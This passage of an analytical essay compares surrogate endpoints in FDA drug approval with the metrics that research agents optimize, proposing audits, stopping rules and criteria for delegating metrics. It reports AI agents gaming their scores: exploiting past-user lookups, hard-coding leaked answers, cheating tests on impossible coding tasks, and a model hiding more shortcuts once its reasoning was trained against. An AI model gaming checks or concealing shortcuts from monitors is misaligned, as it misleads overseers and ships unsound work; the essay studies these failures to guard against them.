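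Half of the runs had no warning that new users would matter, so an agent that used the lookup in those runs was arguably doing what it had been told. If a company's users keep coming back, looking up their past results is a sensible way to predict what they will do next. The 54.0% from the runs with a warning is therefore a fairer figure for reward hacking than the 82.5%. The rates also describe models from earlier in 2026. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) reported in December that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks.

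*Autoresearch with Coding Agents* describes a case in which nobody planted anything. A company with an app that listens to people reciting the Quran from memory needed a program to identify the recited verses from an imperfect transcript. Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex each had three attempts at writing one. A program that did nothing had an error score of 2.0. Claude's programs averaged 0.078, and Codex's averaged 0.007.

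Codex was only modestly ahead after thirteen experiments, when the last Claude run stopped. It then spent the rest of its runs writing special cases for individual recordings. Its final programs contained between 19 and 41 verse numbers typed directly into the code, while Claude's contained none. The scoring program made this easy because it printed the correct verses whenever a program got a recording wrong. The instructions did not forbid using them.

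### Training pressure on written reasoning

Much of the evidence about shortcuts comes from reading what models write while they work, as the monitor in the August study did. That writing can itself become an optimization target. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) examines a small training run in which the training process could access a model's written reasoning and put direct optimization pressure on it.

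*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the figures for this run, which did not contribute to any product. Hacking-related terms, used as a measure of open discussion of shortcuts, appeared 61% less often in the model's reasoning, while the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Solutions with the typical features of a shortcut became 26% more common.

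If those features are a fair count, the number of shortcuts rose from 100 at the start to 126 by the end. The model did not mention about 11 of the first 100 and 46 of the 126. Someone who tracked only the words would have wrongly concluded that the problem had shrunk by more than half. In a comparable run where the training process could not see the reasoning, the model discussed shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start, which suggests that the pressure on the reasoning caused the decline in mentions.

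Anacetrapib similarly lowered the routine laboratory reading of LDL cholesterol by more than it lowered the cholesterol itself. The owner of a research agent can therefore use the agent's reasoning to find out what it did, but should keep any measure of that reasoning out of the score.

### Which gains carried over

The amount of search does not explain which gains carried over to new tests. The agents that worked on several benchmarks tried about 150 methods for each failure, and the jailbreak teams with one benchmark each trained about 150 methods per team, but only the first group's winning methods transferred.

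The Quran app is further evidence that hard optimization is not in itself the problem. For a second round, the researchers set aside hidden recordings, told the agents about them, stopped printing the correct answers and isolated the runs from one another. The typed-in verse numbers disappeared, though nobody can tell which of the four changes was responsible. Codex still pushed its error on the visible recordings below 0.01 in two of three runs. On the hidden recordings, its error in finding and separating verses averaged 0.085, which was better than Claude's 0.121. Codex's extra effort on the visible recordings neither improved nor worsened its results on the hidden ones.

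Codex did worse on the full score, 0.251 against 0.121, because of a single recording. The score penalized treating ordinary speech as recitation, and the hidden test had only two recordings of ordinary speech, so one mistake added 0.5. When a score combines a measurement from two cases with one from more than a hundred, the result depends mostly on those two cases.

Benchmarks that agents build for other agents can be tested in a similar way. In *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), Li, Jin and colleagues at Meta and several universities had an agent write tasks that AI models would find difficult. The agent's score improved when the models did badly, so it could have succeeded by writing impossible tasks. The researchers therefore required a reference solution that scored at least 0.9, had the agent's own underlying model review the tasks, and kept one of the tested models out of the loop. When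 people gave detailed directions and source material for one benchmark, the two models inside the loop scored 43.5 and 51.2 out of 100, and the one outside scored 39.1. The outside model also scored low, so the tasks were hard in general and not only for the two models inside the loop.

Without human direction, the agent produced a benchmark on which the same models scored between 80 and 90. Those scores come from one run on a topic the agent chose, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that people can't yet let an agent choose the metric it will optimize.

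The gains that carried over came from methods that relied on something also present in the new setting. The method that failed on code needed good initial predictions, and the model had none for code. The method that failed on Sonnet needed clear preferences between answers. Looking up past users stopped working when the users were new. Requiring a method to improve several benchmarks from different sources removes many of these dependencies during the search, because a feature found in only one benchmark doesn't help on the others. It can't remove a dependency on a feature that all the benchmarks share. The mathematics shortcut, for example, relied on a feature that was also present in its out-of-distribution test. Finding such a dependency requires working out what the winning method relies on and testing the method on data where that is missing.

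## Limiting the permission and checking the true outcome

A hidden dependency, such as the one in the mathematics test, can go undetected in every check that people run beforehand. Drug regulators know that markers can have this problem, so they allow a marker for a stated use, often provisionally, and require the drug's maker to measure the true outcome later.

### What the permission names

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets companies use a marker in different ways depending on whether it is a candidate, is reasonably likely to predict benefit, or is validated. The first two columns below follow the FDA's *Surrogate Endpoint Resources for Drug and Biologic Development*, and the last adapts them to agents.

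| Level | Use for a drug | Use for an agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Candidate | Companies may measure it, but it can't support approval | People see the metric, but the agent doesn't select on it |
| Reasonably likely | Accelerated approval, which the FDA can withdraw | The agent selects on it provisionally, with later checks |
| Validated | Traditional approval | The agent selects on it for the kinds of change in the evidence |

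A 2016 law requires the FDA to publish the markers it accepts. The agency's *Table of Surrogate Endpoints That Were the Basis of Drug Approval* lists each marker with the disease, the patients, the type of approval and the way the drug works. Adults and children have separate lists. The agency still decides case by case, and warns companies not to assume that a marker accepted in one setting will be accepted in another.

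The same five columns work for an agent. The example on the left is for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, in which muscles waste away because the body can't make enough of the protein dystrophin.

| Field | FDA entry | Entry for an agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Disease or task | Duchenne muscular dystrophy | Improve the training of small language models |
| Patients or setting | People whose mutation suits this type of drug | Models below one billion parameters, English text |
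| Marker | Dystrophin in muscle | Error after a five-minute run |
| Type of approval | Accelerated | Provisional, until full-length runs confirm the gains |
| Mechanism or allowed actions | Short strands of genetic material that make cells skip a faulty stretch of the gene | Changes to the learning rate and its schedule |

An agent's owner can enforce the last row by blocking access to everything else. The FDA has less control, because doctors may prescribe an approved drug for uses the agency hasn't approved. DeMets and colleagues estimate that hundreds of thousands of patients a year took the heart rhythm drugs tested in CAST for such uses.

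Some permissions depend on earlier evidence about the true outcome. The FDA accepts bone density as the main measure for an osteoporosis drug in men only after the drug has reduced spinal fractures in postmenopausal women. Similarly, an owner could let an agent test changes with short runs on a new model family once the agent's changes to the old one have still worked in full-length runs.

The table has no column for how large the effect on the marker must be, and the dystrophin entry shows why that matters. *Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway* (Kaltenboeck, Ollendorf and Emond, 2026) describes the approval of eteplirsen in 2016. Key FDA staff thought that a drug would need to raise dystrophin to at least 10% of normal to be reasonably likely to help. With eteplirsen, dystrophin reached less than 1% of normal, but the agency approved the drug anyway. In November 2025, trials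 of two similar drugs from the same company found no significant difference from placebo in patients' ability to climb stairs. A permission for an agent should therefore state the smallest gain that counts, and the surrogate threshold effect is meant to set that minimum.

### The evidence behind the entries

The table also doesn't give the evidence for each marker. The researcher Joshua Wallach told the medical news site MDedge that the table was a good first step but that this "key column" was missing.

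Reviews often found little of this evidence. The Institute for Progress' *Proxy Praxis* (2025) cites one that covered 37 markers for chronic diseases other than cancer. For 22 of them, nobody had published a meta-analysis of the trial-level association. Only 3 of the 37 had consistently strong associations. For cancer, the Federation of American Scientists' *Confirming Hope* cites a review of 15 validation studies by the FDA, one of which found a strong correlation with survival. The FDA also considers biological evidence and its own unpublished analyses, so outsiders can't tell whether a marker without a published meta-analysis is a bad one.

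The FDA says it drops a marker if confirmatory trials fail to show the expected benefit. Yet the table lists birth before 37 weeks as a marker for progesterone-type drugs, even though the agency withdrew one such drug, Makena, after its confirmatory trial failed.

New markers face a much harder test. Researchers began seeking formal approval of bone density as a general surrogate in 2013 and got it in December 2025, although the trials they needed already existed. The Institute for Progress complains that the system is strict with new markers and hardly ever re-examines old ones. The Federation of American Scientists wants yearly reviews and a legal power to remove markers that fail them. At an October 2025 meeting summarized in the Duke Clinical Research Institute's *From Survival to Significance*, experts called for a formal grading system whose criteria would include whether the evidence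 comes from individual patients or from whole trials.

Companies that run research agents can learn from this with little effort. A metric that people adopted years ago to compare models by hand can easily become an agent's target without anyone checking the evidence for it. An evidence column and an expiry date for each metric would force someone to review that evidence.

### Accelerated approval

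Accelerated approval gives a marker at the "reasonably likely" level a provisional use. It goes like this:

1. A company shows that its drug improves the marker in a serious disease with few good treatments.
2. Before approval, it starts a confirmatory trial to verify the benefit to patients.
3. By the approval date, the FDA sets conditions such as enrollment targets and deadlines. The drug's label must explain that the benefit is uncertain.
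4. The company reports on the trial every 180 days.
5. If the trial confirms the benefit, the drug gets traditional approval. If it fails, or the company neglects it, the FDA can withdraw the drug.

The second step became a rule only recently. A 2022 law let the FDA require that the confirmatory trial be underway before accelerated approval, and in draft guidance from January 2025, quoted in Gibson Dunn's *FDA to Require Confirmatory Trials Be Underway Prior to Accelerated Approval* (2025), the agency said it "generally intends" to do so. The timing matters because patients who can already get the drug from their doctor are less willing to join a trial and risk getting the placebo. RAPS's *Accelerated approval* reports that the FDA also won't consider accelerated approval if an adequate confirmatory trial isn't feasible. That rule would exclude many metrics that companies might give to agents,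 because nobody has worked out how to measure the true outcome even once.

The FDA gave bevacizumab accelerated approval for advanced breast cancer in 2008 because it delayed the cancer's growth, although it had not been shown to extend survival. Four further trials did not confirm the benefit, and in late 2010 the agency moved to withdraw the approval. The manufacturer appealed, and the withdrawal took effect in late 2011. Kaltenboeck and colleagues attribute the lack of a survival gain partly to deaths caused by the treatment. Many of the people they interviewed said the pathway had worked as intended, but patients had taken the drug for more than three years without the expected benefit.

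Confirmatory trials succeed less often than full approvals suggest. AACR's *Fewer Than Half of Accelerated Approval Drugs Showed Clinical Benefit* (2024) reports on 46 cancer drugs that received accelerated approval between 2013 and 2017:

| Result after more than five years | Share of drugs |
| --- | --- |
| Showed a clinical benefit in a confirmatory trial | 43% |
| Received regular approval | 63% |
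| Lost approval | 22% |
| Still waiting for a result | 15% |

At least nine drugs therefore received regular approval without a demonstrated benefit in survival or quality of life. One reason is that the confirmatory trial may measure another proxy. Among 48 conversions to regular approval over a longer period, 40% were based on survival and 44% on the time before the cancer grew. An owner who confirms five-minute runs with one-hour runs is also checking one proxy against another if the true outcome is the performance of a model trained for a month.

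Confirmatory trials also run late. Kaltenboeck and colleagues cite a 2022 federal review that found 35 of 104 unfinished confirmatory trials were past their original completion date.

The FDA has since become quicker to act. It withdrew six cancer approvals between 1999 and 2021 and has withdrawn 25 since then. One analysis found that the average time to withdrawal fell from 9.5 years in 1992–2013 to 3.2 years in 2014–2024. If those periods refer to approval dates, part of the fall is an artifact, because a drug approved in 2022 can't yet have been on the market for nine years before being withdrawn. In contested cases, the FDA took 30 months to withdraw Makena but, under the new law, seven months to withdraw the myeloma drug Pepaxto.

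Regulators continued to act on confirmatory results in 2026. According to IntuitionLabs, a software company that serves drug makers, Tazverik lost its approvals for a sarcoma and a lymphoma in June after its confirmatory trial revealed a safety problem. In November, the FDA rejected ivonescimab for a form of lung cancer. The drug had delayed the cancer's growth, but *Summit shares fall as FDA rejects closely watched PD-1/VEGF drug* (Gardner, 2026) reports that the agency would not overlook the drug's initial failure to extend survival.

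### What waiting would have cost

The FDA created accelerated approval during the AIDS epidemic, when patients were dying in the time it took trials to count deaths. It approved early HIV drugs because they raised the number of CD4 cells, the immune cells the virus destroys. Later it also accepted a fall in the amount of virus in the blood. The FDA's table now lists undetectable virus as grounds for traditional rather than accelerated approval.

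About 50,000 people in the United States died of AIDS in 1995. Combinations of new drugs came into use over the next year, some of them through accelerated approval, and by 1997 annual deaths had fallen by more than half. If the whole decline had come a year later, more than 25,000 additional people would have died by the end of 1997. That figure overstates the effect of accelerated approval, because some of the drugs did not depend on it and care was improving in other ways, but waiting would clearly have led to a very large number of deaths.

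The benefit in cancer is smaller per patient. Kaltenboeck and colleagues cite an estimate that early access to cancer drugs had added 263,000 years of life across 911,000 patients by 2022, or about three and a half months each. Their interviewees still rejected approving drugs on evidence of safety alone. Manufacturers would then have little reason to run confirmatory trials, and insurers might not pay.

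The case for provisional permission is usually weaker for agents. If the true outcome is the result of a full-length training run, waiting for it takes a few days and some computing time. The case is stronger when the true outcome takes months to measure, such as whether customers stay with a service, and the owner can easily undo the agent's changes.

### Monitoring boards and stopping rules

In a large trial, a data monitoring board of outside doctors and statisticians reviews the results at set intervals. It sees deaths and other serious events by treatment group, while the patients, their doctors and the company normally don't. If doctors knew that one group was doing better, they might stop enrolling patients or treat the groups differently, which could leave the trial without a clear result. The board can recommend ending the trial early, as happened in CAST and the torcetrapib trial.

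Repeated checks make a false alarm more likely. If a drug has no effect, one test at the usual 5% level has a 5% chance of a false alarm, and testing the growing data five times raises that chance to about 14%. Boards therefore use stricter limits. The table gives two standard sets of limits for five equally spaced checks, measured in standard errors of the difference between the groups. Each set keeps the overall chance of a false alarm at 5%.

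| Check | Pocock limits | O'Brien–Fleming limits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2.41 | 4.56 |
| 2 | 2.41 | 3.23 |
| 3 | 2.41 | 2.63 |
| 4 | 2.41 | 2.28 |
| 5 | 2.41 | 2.04 |

The O'Brien–Fleming limits make it very hard to stop a trial on early data, but they barely change the threshold at the final analysis. Many trials set a lower limit for harm than for benefit, because evidence of benefit has to convince doctors to change their practice, while evidence of harm only has to show that no more patients should be given the drug. Boards also use judgment, because a formula can't cover every kind of harm.

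An agent's owner can copy most of this:

- Fix the schedule in advance, for example one check after every 50 experiments.
- Have a person or team outside the project measure the true outcome on cases the agent has never seen.
- Write down beforehand what result will stop the agent, and who can restart it.
- Tell the agent only whether it may continue.

The last rule matters because a check that returns a number gives the agent another score to optimize. Even an answer of "continue" or "stop" gives it some information, but far less than the scores that agents in the weak-to-strong study used to infer hidden labels.

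Stopping the agent may not protect people who already use its work. Kaltenboeck and colleagues point out that a monitoring board protects the patients in a confirmatory trial but not those already taking the drug outside it. Similarly, if an earlier version of the agent's work is already in a product, the stopping rule should also cover whether to remove it.

### Causal Judge Evaluation

Cost is the obstacle to frequent checks. In *Causal Judge Evaluation*, Landesberg and Narayan (2025) propose a method that needs only a small number of true measurements. They study chatbots graded by a cheap language model, but the method suits any cheap score.

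The first step is calibration, as in the Upworthy headline study. Here the curve f, which converts the surrogate score S into the expected true score Y, is estimated from a small sample of one system's answers. In the simple version, the curve cannot slope downward. A second version also accounts for answer length, because language models tend to overrate long answers.

The second step is to audit every new system. On a fresh sample of its answers, the true score minus the predicted score, Y − f(S), should average zero. Suppose the curve predicts an average true score of 0.70 for a new system, but 100 audited answers average only 0.60. If the individual errors have a standard deviation of 0.25, the standard error is 0.025. The gap of 0.10 is four standard errors, so the system fails the audit. The owner can then fit a new curve using that system's own answers. Without a new curve, the method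 does not report an absolute score such as 0.70 for that system, though it may still report a ranking.

Landesberg and Narayan tested this on 4,961 prompts and five systems. GPT-5 supplied the "true" scores, and GPT-4.1 nano supplied the cheap ones at about a sixteenth of the price. They fitted the curve on one system, and three of the other four passed the audit. The fourth, which they had told to give poor and confusing answers, failed because the curve overestimated its score by 0.31 on a 0-to-1 scale.

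Calibration mattered more for estimating systems' absolute scores than for ranking them. Raw scores ordered 91% of system pairs correctly, and calibration that accounted for length raised this to 94%. But the 95% confidence intervals around the raw scores never contained the true value in 50 repetitions, while the corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) observed the same complete failure of uncorrected intervals in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*.

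The paper's claim that the ranking survived the failed audit makes sense only if 0.48 is the poor system's uncorrected score. The paper calls it the corrected score and gives about 0.75 for the others. If 0.48 already includes the correction of 0.31, the uncorrected score was 0.79, which would have put the worst system first. Either way, an error of that size can easily reverse a ranking of closely matched systems, as an agent's successive versions usually are.

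In the main example, the method cost $4.05 instead of $55, about 14 times less, but the $4.05 excludes audits. At the example's prices, auditing the other four systems with 200 answers each would add about $1.80 and reduce the saving to roughly ninefold.

There are more serious limits for research agents. The "true" scores came from another language model, so the test can't reveal errors that both models share. The audit checks only an average, so a system can pass if overrating on some kinds of question cancels underrating on others. Nobody had optimized the five systems against the surrogate score. Optimizing the score may change how it relates to quality, so the owner should audit the version the agent finally keeps, even if earlier versions passed.

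An agent's owner should also use a different model from the agent's for the outside check, because a model may overrate its own work. In a coding test, GPT-4o mini overrated its own programs by 0.065 even after calibration.

### How many cases an audit needs

An audit that finds no error is reassuring only if its sample was large enough to detect one. Landesberg and Narayan suggest 50 to 200 true measurements for each system. With a standard deviation of 0.25, 50 measurements give an 80% chance of detecting an average error of 0.10, and 200 give the same chance of detecting an error of 0.05. Audits of these sizes will often miss smaller errors.

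The same reasoning applies to checking the true outcome. Suppose an agent has spent a week tuning a coding assistant, and the true outcome is whether engineers accept its solutions. The owner wants a 90% chance of detecting a fall of 5 percentage points in the acceptance rate, with a 5% chance of a false alarm. The old and new versions attempt the same tasks, and the engineers don't know which version wrote which solution.

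The two versions will get the same verdict on most tasks. Suppose that engineers accept only the old version's solution on 8% of tasks and only the new version's on 3%, which makes the difference 5 points. The variance of the difference on a single task is then

0.08 + 0.03 − 0.05² = 0.1075.

The number of tasks is

(1.645 + 1.282)² × 0.1075 / 0.05² ≈ 369,

where 1.645 corresponds to the 5% chance of a false alarm and 1.282 to the 90% chance of detection. If the two versions attempted different tasks, and the acceptance rate fell from 80% to 75%, the owner would need about 1,190 tasks for each version.

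The number rises steeply as the harm gets smaller. The table assumes that the verdicts still differ on 11% of tasks.

| Fall in acceptance rate | Tasks needed |
| --- | --- |
| 10 points | 86 |
| 5 points | 369 |
| 2 points | About 2,350 |
| 1 point | About 9,400 |

An audit of 369 tasks has a 14% chance of detecting a one-point fall. If each weekly audit compares the new version with the one from the previous audit, an agent can lose a point every week and usually pass. The owner should instead compare every version with the one from before the agent started. After five weeks, the total loss is then 5 points, and the audit has about a 90% chance of detecting it.

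If each audit has a 5% chance of a false alarm, ten audits on fresh tasks have a 40% chance of at least one. Lowering each audit's chance to 0.5% solves this but raises its size from 369 tasks to about 640. A rule that usually needs fewer tasks is to pause the agent after an alarm, repeat the audit with 369 new tasks, and stop for good only if the second audit also fails. The chance of wrongly stopping for good over ten audits is then about 2.5%, but a real 5-point fall leads to a permanent stop 81% of the time instead of 90%.

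Rare but serious harms need a separate calculation because they hardly affect an average. If a new version deletes a user's files in one task out of a thousand, testers would need to run about 2,300 tasks for a 90% chance of seeing it happen at least once.

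## Deciding which metrics to leave to an agent

Audits cost money and can miss rare harms, so the owner of a research agent also has to decide which metrics the agent should optimize. The seven criteria below synthesize the medical and AI evidence, but they are not an established standard.

| Criterion | Medical source | Evidence that satisfies it | Sign that it fails |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Outcome: people can state the true outcome and sometimes measure it | CAST counted deaths as well as extra heartbeats | A written definition, and measurements for some past changes | The only argument for a change is its score |
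| 2. Side routes: the owner blocks or tracks every known way around the outcome | Torcetrapib raised blood pressure | A causal diagram, with a block or a side-effect measure for each route | A side-effect measure worsens as the score improves |
| 3. Track record: past effects on the proxy predicted effects on the outcome | Drugs that lower LDL in different ways all prevent heart attacks | Predictions that hold for changes left out of the calculation | Large gains on the proxy bring no gain in the outcome |
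| 4. Actions: the agent makes only the kinds of change in that record | Statin trials did not predict the effect of torcetrapib | Access controls that match the record | The agent proposes a new kind of change |
| 5. Search: the agent searches no harder than people have tested | High haemoglobin targets harmed patients | Test runs with more search than planned still improve the outcome | The score passes the highest level anyone has checked |
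| 6. Measurement: the agent can't alter or probe the scoring | Monitoring boards keep interim results from the company | An isolated scoring program and few submissions | Gains vanish when a clean copy rescores the work |
| 7. Confirmation: a test of the true outcome comes before any permanent harm | Confirmatory trials | A scheduled test, large enough to detect the harm that matters | People release results on the score alone |

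### Which criteria can offset one another

An agent should not select on a metric if nobody can measure the true outcome, if the agent can alter the scoring, or if its results can do permanent harm before anyone checks them. Without some measurements of the true outcome, nobody can build a track record, find out how much search is safe or run a confirmatory test. If the agent can rewrite the scoring program, evidence from the old program no longer applies. The risk of permanent harm depends less on the metric than on what people do with the results. For example, an agent that designs drugs on a computer harms nobody until someone gives a drug to a patient, so a company can test the drug first.

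Probing is a matter of degree, and a tight limit on submissions keeps it small.

The other four criteria can partly make up for one another. A limited track record matters less if the true outcome is easy to measure, because the owner can check every version the agent keeps. Restricting the agent's actions closes side routes that nobody thought to list. For example, an agent that can only change the learning rate can't choose training text that resembles the test. If some side routes remain open, limiting the search makes the agent less likely to find a rare exploit.

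A metric's long track record is not evidence that it will work for kinds of action outside that record, and pooling different kinds of change can make a metric look predictive when it isn't predictive for any of them. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026) constructs two classes of change to an AI product. Within each class, the effect on the test score is unrelated to the effect on users. When the classes are pooled, the two effects have a squared correlation of 0.81, because one class has higher averages on both. A rule based on the pooled data was supposed to release useless or harmful changes at most 5% of the time, but in the weaker class, 10.6% of the changes it released were useless or harmful.

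### Four verdicts

| Verdict | What the agent may do | When it applies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alone | Keep whatever scores best | All seven criteria hold for everything the agent can do |
| Within limits | Keep the best result inside limits that the owner enforces | All seven hold, but only inside those limits |
| Under review | Propose changes for a person to accept or reject | Outcome, measurement and confirmation hold, but the track record is thin or side routes remain open |
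| Not as a target | Nothing, though people may still report the metric | Outcome, measurement or confirmation fails, or the track record is bad |

If a marker is largely untested, a person can judge whether each change makes sense. But review won't help much if the marker has failed repeatedly, as HDL cholesterol has, because the changes that reach the reviewer will be no better than random ones.

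Review also requires people who can recognize a bad change. The owner can test the reviewers by slipping in some changes already known to be harmful. If they approve half of them, the metric should not be a target.

The four verdicts resemble an OECD scale of autonomy, which *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reproduces. A system at the lowest level only makes recommendations. At higher levels it acts once a person approves, acts unless a person stops it, or acts with no human involvement. The OECD scale rates a whole system, but the verdicts apply to one metric at a time, so the same agent might work alone on proofs and need approval to change a model's safety training.

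The limits can include a minimum gain. Schultzberg calculates one for a customer support chatbot. The score is the share of sampled replies that are correct, and the true outcome is the share of problems solved without a human agent or a repeat contact within seven days. In the example, effects on the score account for 60% of the variation in effects on the outcome. To keep the chance of releasing a useless or harmful change below 10%, the company should release a change only if the score rises by at least 2.94 percentage points. It can drop a change if the score falls by more than 3.02 points, and should test everything in between on real users.

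This rule releases 14% of changes and drops 6%, so the other 80% still need a test on users. Even a fairly good proxy therefore replaces only a small share of the true measurements. If the score were twice as noisy, the minimum gain would rise to 5.18 points.

### Seven metrics

The verdicts below assume a typical setup. An owner with better or worse evidence could reach a different one.

| Metric | True outcome | Weakest point | Verdict |
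| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Proof checker with a fixed theorem statement | A valid proof of the theorem | The statement may not express the intended question | Alone |
| Program speed under a strong test suite | Users get the same results faster | Cases that the tests leave out | Within limits |
| Validation loss on fresh data | A model that does better on new tasks | Gains that depend on short runs or on one kind of text | Within limits |
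| Safety benchmark suite | A model that behaves safely in use | Harms that have no benchmark | Under review |
| AI judge's score of an agent's working process | Sound work | The agent writes what the judge reads | Not as a target |
| Click-through rate | Readers who are glad they clicked | Misleading headlines also attract clicks | Under review |
| Laboratory biomarker | Patients who live longer or feel better | Unknown effects of a new drug | Under review |

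### Proof checkers

A proof checker is barely a proxy, because any proof it accepts is valid unless the checker has a bug or the agent has interfered with it. The remaining risk is that the theorem isn't the one people wanted proved.

*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) tests AI models on 68 open problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. The models write their proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Only the text of the proof leaves the agent's isolated environment. In a separate environment, a program called Comparator checks that the theorem and every definition it depends on match a trusted copy. Comparator also allows only Lean's three standard axioms and runs every step through Lean's kernel, the small core program that verifies proofs. Because these checks run separately, an agent that alters its own copy of Lean does not affect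 the verdict.

People still have to trust the kernel, Comparator and the isolation. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) describes a Lean bug, since fixed, that allowed success to be reported even though no theorem had passed the ordinary check. It warns that AI provers will exploit any such loophole if that raises their reward. A very long search for a proof can also find bugs in the checker, so the owner should recheck important proofs after every fix to Lean.

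The theorem statement needs human attention because, as *From Pen-and-Paper to Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) points out, the kernel checks proofs, not statements. An earlier agent disproved one Erdős problem's claim under one meaning of "density" and proved it under another, and the claim is still open under a third. An agent that could choose the meaning could choose the easiest one. For the Erdős benchmark, AI wrote the formal statements of 17 problems, and Bloom reviewed each one.

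All this assumes that the true outcome is a valid proof. Twenty-five Fields Medalists disagree in a declaration that Tao (2026) published as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They call solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. They write that solving a famous problem used to be a sure sign of new insights, which mathematicians then spent years simplifying and teaching. Under the criteria, solved problems have a good track record as a proxy for understanding, but that record consists of human proofs. Machine proofs are a new kind of intervention, and they may arrive too fast for anyone to learn from them.

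Gowers replies in *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter* (2026) that mathematicians have never agreed on whether the goal is understanding or solving problems. Some solve problems to gain understanding, while others need understanding to solve the problems they care about. Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind adds in *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) that ideas of what counts as understanding have changed before, and that mathematicians can study machine proofs as they study human ones.

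Whether to leave a proof checker to an agent depends on what mathematics is for, which the criteria can't determine. Someone who only needs to know whether a theorem is true can leave the checker to an agent. A department that wants its members to understand more mathematics should put the same metric under review, with people choosing the problems and deciding which proofs are worth studying. Adamczewski and Bloom note that even a famous problem may be solved by a small variation on known methods, and that experts may need considerable time to tell whether a proof contains a new idea.

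### Program speed and validation loss

A program's speed is easy to measure directly, but an agent could make the program faster by breaking something the tests don't cover. For example, it could store the answers to the test cases, drop a rare feature or use far more memory.

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests in 45% of attempts at impossible coding tasks. Most tasks are possible, so this rate isn't typical. But the task of making a program faster can become impossible without anyone noticing, because there is a limit to how fast the program can run without cheating. The owner should therefore stop the search once gains are too small to distinguish from measurement noise.

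Software also has an advantage over medicine. The old program usually gives the right answers, so the owner can run both versions on random inputs and compare the outputs. If the new version is wrong on one input in 10,000, comparing 30,000 inputs has a 95% chance of revealing the error. With hidden tests, a cap on memory and an easy way to restore the old version, an agent can do most of this work within limits.

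Validation loss is a model's average error in predicting text it did not train on. Fresh text prevents the agent from gaining by memorizing the test, but the scores still depend partly on luck. Suppose 1,000 versions are equally good and each score has a random error of 0.01. The best score will then look about 0.032 better than that version's true score. Giving each version its own fresh sample doesn't help, because the winner will be the version with the luckiest sample. The winner needs another score, on text that wasn't used to choose it.

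Metrics of this kind have some track record. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) reports that when a new model design or training procedure improves results on several benchmarks, it tends to help on other tasks too. This supports letting an agent change the design and training procedure, but not the training text, because the agent could pick text that resembles the validation sample. Since the evidence comes from several benchmarks, an improvement in a single loss figure needs to be confirmed on other tasks and in full-length runs.

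### Safety benchmarks and process scores

The evidence for safety benchmarks has improved, because methods that Anthropic's agents found using several benchmarks also worked on hidden ones. Agents should still optimize these benchmarks only under human review, because some harms have no benchmark, the winning methods can have side effects right up to the permitted limit, and a released model can do irreversible harm. Before anyone uses a winning method, a person should read it and see the results of a separate audit.

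Other people, such as regulators, may also rely on the same scores. Salaudeen and colleagues point out that the EU's AI Act refers to benchmarks in its criteria for which models pose a systemic risk and therefore have more obligations. They warn that a benchmark that doesn't measure the real risk gives false security. If an agent has optimized those benchmarks, a regulator can learn less from the scores than it appears, so some benchmarks should be kept out of the agent's search.

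Some teams have a language model read the record of an agent's work and grade the agent's process. Yan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Endpoint-Conditioned Process Value*, treat these process scores as surrogates and ask what they add to the information a team already has. Their agents wrote tests for known software bugs without seeing the fixes. Without the fix, a developer can see that a test fails on the faulty code, but not whether it fails because of the bug. The researchers had the real fixes, so they could check whether each test passed once the bug was gone and still failed after an unrelated change.

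Of 1,255 attempts, 722 produced a test that failed on the faulty code, but only 208 of those tests were good. Predictions based on the visible result and the cost ranked a successful attempt above an unsuccessful one about 83% of the time. Adding process scores from four smaller judges, with 4 to 14 billion parameters, did not detectably improve the predictions. Scores from a judge with 32 billion parameters raised the figure to about 88%, but simple counts, such as how many files the agent read and how often it ran its test, provided most of the same gain.

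The process score was most useful for the weakest agent. It raised the figure by 11 percentage points for an agent with 4 billion parameters, but by only about 1 point for one with 14 billion, which could be chance. This is awkward, since people are more likely to leave a capable agent unsupervised. (All of these models are small by current standards, and 91% of the good tests came from two of the seven software projects.)

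When Yan and colleagues also gave the largest judge the visible result, its scores predicted success much better, but mostly because the scores repeated what the team already knew.

The study measured how well the scores predict success from one attempt to another. It did not change any agent to raise its process score, so it provides no evidence that raising the score improves the work. The training run in Google's Gemini 4 Argon report suggests that it may do the opposite, since the model left more of its shortcuts unmentioned once training put pressure on its written reasoning. Yan and colleagues note, however, that rewards for individual steps have helped in training. That benefit is most plausible where a step is right or wrong in itself, as in mathematics, and much less plausible for a general grade of how well an agent worked.

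A judge can also get the direction of a change wrong. In Schultzberg's example, a judge accepts 90% of good answers and 5% of bad ones. A new version of a product raises the share of good answers from 63% to 65%, but the judge accepts only 87% of the new version's good answers, perhaps because their style is unfamiliar. The share of all answers it accepts falls from 58.55% to 58.3%, so a real improvement looks like a decline. Testing more answers would make the estimate more precise but wouldn't correct this error. An agent could use the same fault to raise its score without improving its answers, by writing in a style the judge prefers.

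### Click-through rates and biomarkers

A click comes from a real person, so an agent can't forge one as easily as it can edit a file. But the agent can still mislead that person, and a headline that withholds the point of a story may attract more clicks than an honest one.

Schultzberg looked at 183 pairs of Upworthy headlines, and a language model rated how clearly each one described what readers would get. Changes in this rating accounted for only 2.3% of the variation in changes in clicks, even after a correction for noise. The rule would have required a gain of 134 points on a 100-point scale to release a headline on its rating alone, so it released none. Schultzberg used clicks as the outcome, but a squared correlation is the same in both directions, so a rise in clicks was almost useless in these data for predicting whether a headline had become more informative. The ratings came from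 a single language model, so this is only weak evidence about what readers got out of the articles.

Click-through rate belongs under review unless a company has its own evidence that clicks predict return visits. The company can look for this evidence in its past A/B tests. If clicks have predicted return visits for one kind of change, it can let an agent make that kind of change within limits.

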